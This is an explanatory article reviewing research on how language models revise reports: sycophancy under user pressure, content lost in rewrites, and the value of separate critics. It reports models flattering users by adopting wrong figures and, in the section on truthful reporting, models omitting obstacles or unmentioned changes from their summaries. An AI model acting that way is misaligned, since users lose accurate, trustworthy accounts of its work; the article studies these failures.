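GPT-5.2's score did not change when the user rejected its answer or proposed a wrong one. Opus 4.5's score also held after a rejection, but it fell 21 points when the user proposed a wrong answer. These are net results, so an unchanged score could reflect equal numbers of helpful and harmful changes.

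Information about the user reduced accuracy more on a second set of questions, for which the researchers invented user beliefs and preferences that conflicted with the correct answer. Accuracy fell from 87% to 49% for GPT-5.2, from 89% to 55% for Opus 4.5, and from 83% to 24% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 acknowledged the influence of this information in only 26% of cases. An assistant that remembers a user's enthusiasm for a company could therefore skew a figure even after a neutral "please check this". Having another model filter out such information first restored part of the lost accuracy.

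In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in full-length answers to difficult requests, for example by swapping a name or number or by leaving out a crucial detail. Models then tried to improve the answers with or without a user's comment on the error. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86.3% of the errors without a comment and 95.6% with one. The much smaller Qwen3-8B repaired 42.7% without a comment and 77.9% with one.

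Without a comment, Gemini would probably correct fewer of its own conflated figures than it did in this test, because it had planted the test errors itself in another model's answers. In real conversations where users had complained about an answer, Gemini resolved 70% of the problems without seeing the complaint and 89% with it. These rates are less certain, because a model judged whether the problems were resolved and human annotators agreed with it only weakly.

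Telling a model which fact it missed can help more than asking it to be careful. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) examined a model's damaging mistakes in games, most of which came from misreading evidence it already had. Five sentences advising the model to check did not make it more likely to choose a successful next step, but a note stating the missed fact did.

The experiments most clearly suggest that a model revising a report may change a figure toward one the user supplies, whether or not the user's figure is right. The measured rates are less likely to apply to reports. A report's sources may be in the conversation, which should make a wrong suggestion easier to reject. Also, when the user expresses a vague doubt about a whole report, there are many correct figures the model could wrongly change. None of these experiments put a conflated figure in a long report and varied only the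 wording of the request.

### Where the tendency comes from

A chat model usually learns first to predict text (pre-training), then to imitate example conversations (instruction tuning), and then from choices that people or other models made between pairs of answers (preference training). Sharma and colleagues found that people often prefer answers that agree with the user, and many researchers have since blamed preference training for sycophancy.

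Yang, Zehr and colleagues dispute this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026). They tested three small model families whose developers had released a version from each training stage, using three benchmarks that covered factual questions, opinions and personal advice. On average, the models were about as sycophantic after instruction tuning as they were at the end of training. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

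The factual benchmark most closely resembles a dispute over a figure. It measures how often models abandon a correct answer under increasingly forceful objections.

| Model | Pre-training | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

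All three models often gave in to the wording of the request before they had seen any preference data, and preference training made two of them give in less often. SmolLM3's rate of giving in also changed at intermediate stages of training, falling to 24.5% before instruction tuning more than doubled it.

The results weaken the usual explanation but do not rule out preference data as a cause. In all three families' data, the preferred answers were more sycophantic than the rejected ones by the researchers' internal measure. Larger models that had gone through preference training wrote much of the instruction data, so the tendency could have entered that way. Results from three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters also may not hold for the largest commercial ones. On the opinion benchmark, the largest rise after instruction tuning was OLMo 3's gain of 11.7 points, which came in a final round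 of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers rather than in either suspected stage.

### The cost of resisting the user

A model that never gave way would keep a wrong figure of $5.2bn even after the user pasted in the correct line from the accounts. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) uses the term "correction selectivity" for the ability to accept correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones. The benchmark has 600 multiple-choice items and applies three kinds of pressure: doubt, an appeal to authority and an explicit wrong answer. Among the seven assistants tested, willingness to change answers did not necessarily mean that a model changed the ones that were wrong.

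Training a model to resist pressure can make it less responsive to evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models to keep correct answers when a user suggested a wrong one. On a set of fact-checking questions, this training reduced Llama-3.1-8B's harmful changes by 32.9 points, but it also reduced the model's helpful changes by about 50 points when the researchers supplied a passage supporting the correct answer. Training models both to resist pressure and to respond to evidence worked better, but it still failed to improve both behaviours in seven of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

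Before any of this training, the wording of evidence affected how often the models corrected wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 60.7% of its wrong answers when it received the evidence as a reference note, but 53.9% when the same text followed "I think". The other three models showed the same pattern. Writing "The annual accounts give revenue of $4.2bn" may therefore lead to more corrections than writing "I think revenue was $4.2bn".

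More recent models show a similar trade-off. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two versions each of GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 on exam questions, with a claim attributed to either the user or a source described as reliable. Half of the claims were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the claim in 21% of cases when it came from the user and 27% when it came from the reliable source. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus looks much less sycophantic, but it ignored most of the well-supported corrections.

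Shapira and colleagues argue that models give way to users largely because they treat any claim in the conversation as evidence and give it too much weight. They found that models gave way about as often when told that the user would never see the answer, which is hard to explain if the models were trying to please the user. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their minds usually followed the source. An analyst's note that gave revenue as $6bn could therefore mislead a model more than the user's guess.

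Simply telling a model not to be sycophantic does not reliably solve the problem. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, such prompts made models less responsive to reliable sources as well as to users. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) studied wording that takes a view for granted on moral questions, preferences and debates, much as "great to see 49% growth" takes the figure for granted. It found that telling a model not to be sycophantic could make it more so.

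A model can avoid this trade-off, though. In Tran's experiment, the small model Phi-4 made only 8 harmful changes in 200 questions when the user rejected its answer and proposed a wrong one, but 50 helpful changes when the user proposed the correct one.

### Giving way to the user and approving one's own text

A model may leave an error in place during revision because the user seems to approve of it, or because the model doesn't detect it. In Tran's experiment, Qwen corrected none of its 81 wrong answers when the user asked for the answer again, and two when the user said "yes, that's correct". The user's approval can't have kept many errors in place, because Qwen also left them uncorrected without it.

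The models in *Who Flips?* also gave up correct answers more often, by 7.1 points on average, when told that they had written the wrong argument themselves in an earlier session. A desire to please the user doesn't explain this effect, which is consistent with earlier experiments that found models are lenient toward their own text.

A neutral request may be enough to correct the $5.2bn if the model kept it because of the user's praise. If the model misunderstood the figure, the error will probably remain until someone supplies the right value or the line in the accounts that contains it.

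## What a rewrite repairs and what it damages

Even with the wrong figure identified, a model can damage correct passages when it rewrites the report. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both repairs and damage in long reports by deep research agents. Their test, Mr Dre, follows each report through one or more revisions and records what the agent adds and loses.

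### How Mr Dre scores a revision

The researchers tested five agents: the smaller o4-mini version of OpenAI's Deep Research, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, LangChain's Open Deep Research (running mainly on GPT-4.1-mini), and two open systems, Tongyi Deep Research and DR Tulu. The agents wrote reports on 266 questions from three existing sets: ResearchRubrics and Dr. Bench, which cover general topics, and ResearcherBench, which covers AI. Each question comes with a list of requirements for a good report, with an average of 13 to 26 requirements depending on the set.

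GPT-4.1-mini judged whether a report met each requirement fully, partly or not at all. The weighted average of these scores is the report's coverage. The agent then received one of three kinds of feedback:

- Self-reflection was an open request: "Please reflect on your current report and revise it."
- Content feedback was a targeted request that named something missing or wrong.
- Format feedback asked for a change in presentation, such as bullet points or a short summary, which should leave the content intact.

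Three measures describe the result. The incorporation rate is the share of requested changes that the agent fully makes. The break rate is the share of requirements at least partly met before the revision that score lower after it. Citation faithfulness is the share of cited claims that the cited source supports. Two of the researchers checked 60 of the judgements behind the break rate and agreed with about 96% of them.

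None of these measures tests numerical accuracy. If a report has to discuss the invented company's growth, it might meet that requirement equally well whether it gives the figure as 49% or 20%. Citation faithfulness comes closer, but it doesn't cover figures without citations, and the judge read short summaries of the sources, which may have left out the relevant number.

### Results of a single revision

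| Agent | Content requests fulfilled | Break rate, content | Break rate, format | Break rate, self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 93.6% | 29.7% | 14.8% | 14.9% |
| Perplexity | 92.6% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 20.5% |
| LangChain | 93.0% | 38.6% | 23.9% | 8.5% |
| Tongyi | 90.2% | 31.5% | 23.2% | 9.9% |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | 14.0% | 11.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a lower range of 16% to 28%, which matches the average of each agent's three break rates.

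When told only to reflect, most agents gained no coverage, even though they could search the web again while revising. LangChain's agent improved by 3 to 4 points on each of the three question sets, but OpenAI's and Perplexity's lost coverage on all three. The changes for Tongyi and DR Tulu were under one point. Because the agents had access to search, this was not a test of intrinsic self-correction.

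When the user named a fault, the agents made over 90% of the requested changes, but coverage usually fell. Suppose a report meets 12 of 20 equally important requirements and the user asks for one more. Making that change gains one requirement, but at the average break rate of 31.5%, the agent damages nearly four of the 12 already met. Measured coverage fell by at most 11.5 points, less than this example suggests. Some requirements dropped only from full to partial credit, and a rewrite can also meet requirements that nobody mentioned. DR Tulu, which had the lowest break rate, was the only agent to gain coverage on any question set.

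Even when a user asked only for a change in style, the agent could remove content. In one example, a user asked for more varied sentence lengths in an article about the software company Palantir. The agent's new version left out a paragraph about the company's stock market listing and its early dependence on government contracts.

### Lost citations

Citation faithfulness fell after self-reflection on every question set for all four agents that cite sources. (Tongyi's developers did not train it to write citations.) Faithfulness fell by 2 to 10 points for three of the agents and by 56 to 67 points for Perplexity's, which dropped all its citations in 68% of these revisions. A figure without a citation may still be correct, but it is harder for a reader to check.

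LangChain's agent, by contrast, added mostly unsupported claims. After self-reflection, its average report contained about 11 more claims, but the number supported by a cited source rose by fewer than two. Its coverage improved partly because it wrote more. A user who asks for improvements to a market report could similarly receive extra statistics that no source backs.

### Several rounds of feedback

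The researchers also ran three revisions in a row on 75 of the questions, with a new content request each time. They compared the results with those of an ideal agent that makes every requested change and breaks nothing. After the third revision, OpenAI's agent was 9 coverage points behind this ideal and Perplexity's was 26 behind. Perplexity's and Tongyi's agents made almost no overall progress. Citation faithfulness kept falling for every agent that cites sources.

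The agents also undid their own earlier fixes. Perplexity's agent satisfied 90% of requests after the first revision, but by the end of the third only 66% of all requests so far remained satisfied, even though the earlier feedback was still in its context. A user who corrects the revenue in one round and asks for a better introduction in the next should check the revenue again.

Coverage rose and break rates fell as the number of faults named in a single request increased. A user who has found three wrong figures would probably do better to list them in one request than in three.

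### Feedback on the research process

An agent that gets content feedback learns what is missing. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents advice on how to do the research, such as using quarterly filings rather than annual summaries. The agents had to find the facts themselves.

The researchers ran LangChain's agent with three models on 50 research tasks. GPT-5.2 graded the reports against nearly 2,000 requirements, with no partial credit. The table shows how many requirements each revision newly met and how many it no longer met.

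| Model | Self-reflection | First revision with process feedback | Second revision with process feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | +174, −112 | +393, −126 | +237, −211 |
| GPT-4.1 | +158, −145 | +374, −166 | +219, −281 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +199, −198 | +301, −166 | +197, −123 |

When DeepSeek was asked to reflect, its gains and losses almost cancelled out, although it ran 32 searches per report instead of 23. On factual accuracy requirements, it gained 105 and lost 123. Process feedback roughly doubled the gains for the two GPT models, while their losses rose only slightly. As in RefineBench, the feedback came from the same list of requirements that the judge used for scoring, so feedback from a user without such a list would probably help less.

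The second round of process feedback helped less because the reports already met more requirements, so a revision had fewer to gain and more to lose. In that round, GPT-4.1 lost more requirements than it gained. The reports it improved had averaged 45 points out of 100 beforehand, while those it made worse had averaged 66. The accounting formula predicts this pattern for drafts that are already mostly right.

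Finance was the hardest of the ten subject areas. In the first revision with process feedback, the models met 21% to 25% of the finance requirements they had previously missed, compared with 35% to 40% across all subjects. One task was to analyse quarterly cash flow at CME Group, which runs financial exchanges. GPT-4.1's first report used annualised data from other websites, and the feedback was to use the quarterly filings. The revision gave the correct operating cash flow for the first quarter of 2024 but listed the figure for the first quarter of 2025 as unavailable, so the calculations that depended on it failed. It also replaced a correct net income figure with a wrong one and dropped a $500 million note from the list of the company's debts. The report's score fell from 14.0 to 10.1.

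### When only the headline figure changes

A revision can also do what the user asked and still leave errors. Suppose a user tells the model that the invented company's 2025 revenue was $4.2bn. The model corrects only that figure, so the draft still gives growth of 49% and a market share of 20%. A test that checked only the requested change would count this as a success.

| Figure | Original draft | Partial repair | Second repair without the source | Full repair |
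|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 revenue | $3.5bn | $3.5bn | **$2.8bn** | $3.5bn |
| 2025 revenue | **$5.2bn** | $4.2bn | $4.2bn | $4.2bn |
| Growth | **49%** | **49%** | **49%** | 20% |
| Market size | $26bn | $26bn | **$21bn** | $26bn |
| Market share | **20%** | **20%** | **20%** | 16% |
| Wrong figures (in bold) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The partial repair has fewer wrong figures than the draft, but its arithmetic no longer works. This could alert a careful reader, because $4.2bn is only 20% more than $3.5bn, not 49%. But a model that tries to resolve the contradiction without a source might restore the $5.2bn to match the growth rate. Or it might keep the new revenue and change the other inputs, as in the fourth column. Revenue of $2.8bn in 2024 would make 49% growth roughly correct, and a market of $21bn would make a 20% share correct. That version has more errors than the original draft, and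 checking its arithmetic would reveal none of them.

A list of dependent figures makes this less likely. Before editing, the reviser writes down every statement that uses the 2025 revenue, with the calculation behind each figure. The list should include descriptions in words, such as "grew by almost half", and any conclusions that rest on them. The reviser then corrects the revenue from the source, recalculates each item and rewrites the descriptions. The reviser should calculate the growth rate from the two revenues and never work back from the growth rate to a revenue. The list also helps prevent missed edits, the most common error in Kikuta's experiment.

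### Full rewrites and local edits

A model that rewrites a report from scratch has to reproduce every correct figure, and it can miscopy or omit any of them. With local edits, the model writes only the replacement passages, and a program copies everything else unchanged.

Sabharwal and colleagues measured how much text their agents kept between the two revisions with process feedback. GPT-4.1 kept 27% of its cited web pages and under 2% of its five-word sequences, and it lost 24% of the requirements it had met. DeepSeek kept 54% of the pages and 27% of the sequences, and it lost 9% of the requirements. GPT-4.1-mini was in between on all three measures. All three models lost requirements even though their instructions told them to retain whatever remained valid. Three models are too few to show that keeping more text caused the lower losses, and DeepSeek also searched far more than the other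 two.

Chen and colleagues tried two ways to make revisions less destructive. In the first, GPT-4.1 turned the user's comment into a plan of specific local edits, and the agent was given the plan and told to change nothing else. In the second, a separate model, Qwen3-30B, revised the report using a web search tool. The table shows the results for content feedback on the 75-question set.

| Agent and method | Coverage change | Break rate | Change in citation faithfulness |
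|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, comment only | −3.7 | 29.6% | −22.2 |
| OpenAI, edit plan | +2.2 | 16.1% | −26.3 |
| OpenAI, separate reviser | +5.1 | 10.7% | −30.4 |
| DR Tulu, comment only | +0.6 | 25.6% | −4.1 |
| DR Tulu, edit plan | +3.4 | 14.1% | +1.3 |
| DR Tulu, separate reviser | +5.8 | 9.5% | −8.4 |

The edit plan nearly halved the break rate for both agents. The separate reviser lowered it further and so kept more of the content, but it also caused the largest falls in citation faithfulness. Neither method helped much with format requests.

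The agents in Mr Dre used models from 2025, and agents using newer models may have lower break rates. A stronger OpenAI agent based on o3, also from 2025, had a break rate of 19.1% after content feedback, but the researchers could afford to test it on only ten questions.

Stricter local editing worked well in a different kind of document. *RINI* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied research proposals that presented an existing method as new. One approach gave a model the earlier paper and asked it to revise the proposal directly. The RINI system used the same paper but first checked which of the proposal's claims that paper already covered, then made at most four local replacements. A program confirmed that each replaced passage occurred exactly once in the proposal and that the edits stayed within size limits. If the edits failed this check, the system kept the original proposal.

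Among 240 proposals that needed correction, RINI repaired 72.2% and direct revision repaired 39.1%. Across all 360 proposals, human annotators found new errors about who deserved credit in 29 of the direct revisions and in none of RINI's. The experiment doesn't show how much of RINI's advantage came from the local edits, because RINI also had the extra checking step. The experiment also concerned credit for ideas rather than figures. A wrong figure that several other parts of a report depend on might need more than four replacements.

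A model with editing tools may still change parts of a document it was not asked to change. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 professional fields. The models made each edit and then reversed it, for example by splitting an organisation's ledger by type of expense and then merging it again, so a perfect model would end with the original document. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had lost or corrupted 3% to 6% of the content after two edits, and 25% on average after 20. Models did worse on some kinds of document, including earnings statements.

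The researchers then gave four OpenAI models tools to read and write files and run code. The final scores fell by a further 6 points on average, and GPT-5.4's fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. The models wrote out whole files more often than they used code to make changes, so the result is weak evidence about edits that a program confines to a few passages. The tasks also required much more reorganisation than correcting a revenue figure. For a report, it is probably safer to have the software reject any change outside the listed passages, as RINI's did, than to leave the choice to the model.

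An ordinary comparison program, the kind programmers use to review code, can catch the remaining mistakes by marking every difference between the two versions. Every item on the list of dependent figures should appear among the differences, and any other change needs an explanation. In the partial repair above, the program would show one changed figure, although the list had three.

A program that marks changes works best when the edits are local. If a model has rewritten almost every sentence, as GPT-4.1 did, the program will mark nearly the whole report and the user will learn little. It would then be more useful to extract the figures from both versions, each with its company, measure, period and unit, and compare those. Without those labels, the comparison would show 20% in both the original draft and the full repair, but not that the figure referred to market share in the first and growth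 in the second.

### Whether the model reports its changes truthfully

Users often rely on the model's summary of what it changed. A summary such as "corrected the 2025 revenue and updated all related figures" would be false after the partial repair, and a user who trusted it would have no reason to look for the 49%. Conversely, models in Chen, Su and colleagues' experiment on relabelled errors, described earlier, recalculated a wrong result without mentioning that they had done so.

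Recent evidence on how models report their work comes mainly from tests of tasks other than revision. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the models' safety documentation, repeats the finding and notes that the two models otherwise performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. More capable models are therefore not necessarily more likely to report what they failed to do.

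A revision could easily contain a similar omission. A model might be unable to open the company's annual accounts, leave the $5.2bn in place, and report that it had reviewed the revenue section. GPT-4.1's statement that the CME figure was unavailable was more useful, because the user then knew where to look. A user can ask the model to list each figure's old value, new value and source, and to list separately the figures it could not check. The comparison program can verify the old and new values, but someone still has to open the sources to find out whether the model checked them.

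## What a separate critic adds

A user who doubts that a model can revise its own report can give the draft to a separate critic. The critic may differ from the writer in its context, its model or its evidence. A new session of the same model differs only in context, while a different model also has different training. If the report is about a company, a critic that opens the company's accounts has evidence that the writer may have lacked. The next section covers that case.

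In experiments, using a fresh session or another model as the critic has helped less than the analogy with human peer review suggests. These critics often miss the same errors as the writer, and they also object to correct text.

### A fresh session of the same model

*Cross-Context Review*, by Tae-Eun Song, tests whether a model reviews its own work better in a fresh session. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then planted five errors in each, including a false fact, a contradiction and an omission. The same model reviewed each text three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews.

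The main measure is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a reviewer's findings that match a planted error. Recall is another name for the detection rate. F1 is

2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a reviewer reports four faults in a text with five planted errors, and one of the four matches a planted error. Its precision is 25%, its recall is 20% and its F1 is 22%. F1 is high only when both precision and recall are high.

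The table gives the corrected averages. Song calculated F1 for each review and then averaged the scores, so the last column cannot be calculated exactly from the other two.

| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, single review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, text and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
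| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh session that saw only the text did significantly better than a second review in the same session. But it led a single same-session review by only 1.5 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). It raised fewer unmatched objections and found slightly fewer errors. Its lead over the second review may also be partly due to that review's prompt, which asked the model to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned the first time and so steered it away from errors it had already found.

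The first version of the paper made the stronger claim that the fresh session beat all three alternatives, with p-values of 0.008 or less, and that the ranking held in all three runs. The p-values came from only the first run, in which the fresh session scored 37.2%. It scored 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two runs and came first in neither. Song later audited the records and excluded one run of single same-session reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they may not have been the model's unedited output. Excluding that run raised the same-session score from 24.6% to 27.1%. Song also removed figures that the first version had wrongly attributed to another paper.

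The paper's own drafts provided a small test of fresh sessions on natural errors. A fresh session found 15 errors in an early draft, including numbers in the abstract that did not match the tables. Another then found invented or incorrect author names in seven of the 15 references, which the earlier review had missed. Song's first published version still contained the misattributed figures and the false claim about the three runs.

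In the main experiment, the fresh session found only 48% of the planted factual errors. It found 40% of the errors that Song rated critical and 18% of the minor ones. These rates are approximate because a program matched findings to errors partly by comparing keywords with Korean descriptions. Many fresh-session reviews were in English, so the program may have missed some correct findings. It also counted reports of real but unplanted errors as false findings.

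A fresh session may avoid the self-correction blind spot, but it keeps any misunderstanding behind an error, as Tsui's results for natural errors suggest.

### A critic from another family

A model with different training might not share the misunderstanding. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 open models and nine sets of problems, from sudoku to science exams. The critic was the model that wrote the answer, another model from the same family (such as a larger Llama 3), or a model from a different family. It read the problem and the answer, reasoned about them, and judged whether the answer was correct.

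The researchers measured how much a critic would help if the writer kept producing answers until the critic accepted one. They call this the verifier gain, which is the critic's precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) minus the writer's accuracy. Suppose a writer gets 60 of 100 answers right, and a critic accepts 54 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Of the 74 accepted answers, 73% are right, so the gain is 13 percentage points. If the critic accepted only 8 of the wrong answers, the gain would be 27 points.

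Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from critics from another model family. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more of their own and their family's wrong answers, but slightly fewer of other families'. In another test with 12 models, critics also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own.

The newer models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, gained little when asked to check their work, perhaps because they had often already checked it while solving the problem. They used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% and 73% of their solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

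Critics helped most with maths and logic, and less with factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

These gains can't be applied directly to reports, because a user normally edits one draft instead of generating new ones until a critic approves. The comparison between model families may also exaggerate the benefit of using a different model as the critic. A strong model's own answers leave less room for improvement, and its mistakes tend to be on harder problems. A fair test would give every critic the same wrong answers to review.

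### Leniency when authorship is hidden

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, ran such a test with questions about medical images. Six small open models that can read images each answered questions from five datasets. All six then judged each of the 20,394 wrong answers, which gave 122,364 judgements. Each judgement took place in a fresh context that did not show which model had written the answer.

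The researchers asked whether a model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had written that answer itself. Their statistical analysis adjusted for some critics being more lenient than others, and for some writers' errors being easier to accept. They reported the remaining effect of having written the answer as an odds ratio. The odds of acceptance are the number of answers accepted divided by the number rejected, so a critic that accepts 60% has odds of 1.5. An odds ratio of 2 would raise those odds to 3, or 75% accepted.

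The last column of the table translates each ratio into a percentage, for an illustrative critic that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers.

| Model | Odds ratio for its own errors | Own errors accepted, if it accepts 60% of others' |
|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 78% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 83% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 87% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 89% |
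| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 93% |

All six models were more lenient toward their own errors, although none had seen the earlier conversation or a label naming the author. They might have recognised and preferred their own style, so the researchers repeated the test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On average, the models favoured their own answers by 7.1 percentage points more when those answers were wrong. A general preference for their own style therefore can't explain the whole effect. The difference ranged from 26 points for Gemma to −7 for Phi-4.

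Hiding a model's wrong first answer could not help much if the model misread the image in the same way again, which is probably what happened. When the models answered again without seeing their original wrong answers, 79% of the new answers repeated the error or were compatible with it, and only about 8% were right.

The models did better when the researchers replaced the general question "is this answer correct?" with a narrower one. In their method, MirageCheck, the model answers the original question again, and any disagreement between the two answers becomes a neutral question about the image. A fresh session answers that question without seeing either answer, and the model then decides which answer the observation supports. With this method, the models accepted 39.5% of wrong answers, compared with 58.9% for the best alternative method. They were still not good critics. Their average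 accuracy was 61% when right and wrong answers counted equally, and guessing would give 50%.

For the invented company, the equivalent would be to ask the critic which months the $5.2bn covers, rather than whether the revenue is correct. The critic would need a source to answer. The exact rates are unlikely to carry over to reports, because the models were small and accepted wrong answers about medical images far more often than about ordinary images.

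### When writer and critic miss the same errors

How much a critic adds depends on how often it misses the errors that the writer also misses. Suppose each misses 60% of the errors in a draft. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. If the same errors are hard for both, the share is larger. For two reviewers with the same miss rate m and a correlation ρ between their misses, it is

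m² + ρm(1 − m)

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 52% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |

At a correlation of 1, the critic finds the same errors the writer would have found alone. At 0.5, adding the critic raises the share of errors found from 40% to 52%, half the improvement an independent critic would bring.

Different models make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, which probably explains some of this agreement.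 Models from the same developer agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even from different developers.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. The measure divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the two models matched on 91%, the score would be (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full version also accounts for which options each model favours and how strongly. Across 130 models, similarity rose with ability, even between models from different developers.

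Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge answers from 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

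Models' errors can be even more similar in other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. More recent models sometimes make less similar errors. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether agents' work met a list of requirements, and an average of only 16.1% of their errors overlapped on deep research tasks.

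The correlation in the formula describes whether two reviewers overlook the same errors. None of these measures captures that, but Song's follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), gives the counts needed to calculate it. Models from other developers reviewed the same 30 texts with the same 150 planted errors. In one run, a fresh session of Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, so each missed about 60%, as in the example above. They missed 65 of the same errors (43%), whereas independent reviewers with these miss rates would have about 54 misses in common. The correlation between their misses is about 0.31.

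The table shows how many errors different pairs of reviews found between them.

| Two reviews | Errors found, of 150 |
|---|---|
| Claude twice in the writing session | 53 |
| Claude in two fresh sessions | 64 |
| Claude in the writing session, plus GPT-5.4 | 77 |
| Claude in a fresh session, plus GPT-5.4 | 85 |

A Claude review of either kind plus a GPT-5.4 review found significantly more errors than two Claude reviews. But GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. On the 29 texts where a full comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Across runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of errors, and pairs of fresh Claude sessions found 30% to 43%. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the best result only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

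The choice of model mattered too. The cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scored an F1 of 24% to 27%, no better than Claude's reviews of its own work. On the tutorials, which are closer to a report than code is, the outside models all scored between 30% and 42%, compared with 17% to 25% for Claude's four kinds of review. On code, Claude in a fresh session did best. Song did not test these differences between types of text for significance.

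Evidence on natural errors is less encouraging. Song also reanalysed published results in which older models looked for errors in 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2. Replacing one of two same-model reviews with a review by Claude 3 Opus changed the detection rate for faulty responses by only 0.5 percentage points, which was not significant.

An average correlation can also hide errors that nearly every critic misses, such as the invented company's $5.2bn figure, which nothing else in the draft contradicts.

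### False alarms and invented faults

Critics also report faults that are not there. This is easy to measure in code, because researchers can run a program to check whether it works. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one. The models had to judge, without running each program, whether it met its written requirements. One prompt asked only for a verdict, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a fix.

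The table shows how often the models rejected correct programs on one of the three sets of tasks, HumanEval.

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

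Every model rejected more correct programs when it also had to propose a fix than when it gave only a verdict. The prompts asked for the verdict first, so the request to explain and repair any fault seems to have been enough to make the models more likely to report one. The stricter judgements brought little benefit. The number of faulty programs GPT-4o accepted fell from four to zero, but the number of correct ones it rejected rose from 43 to 120.

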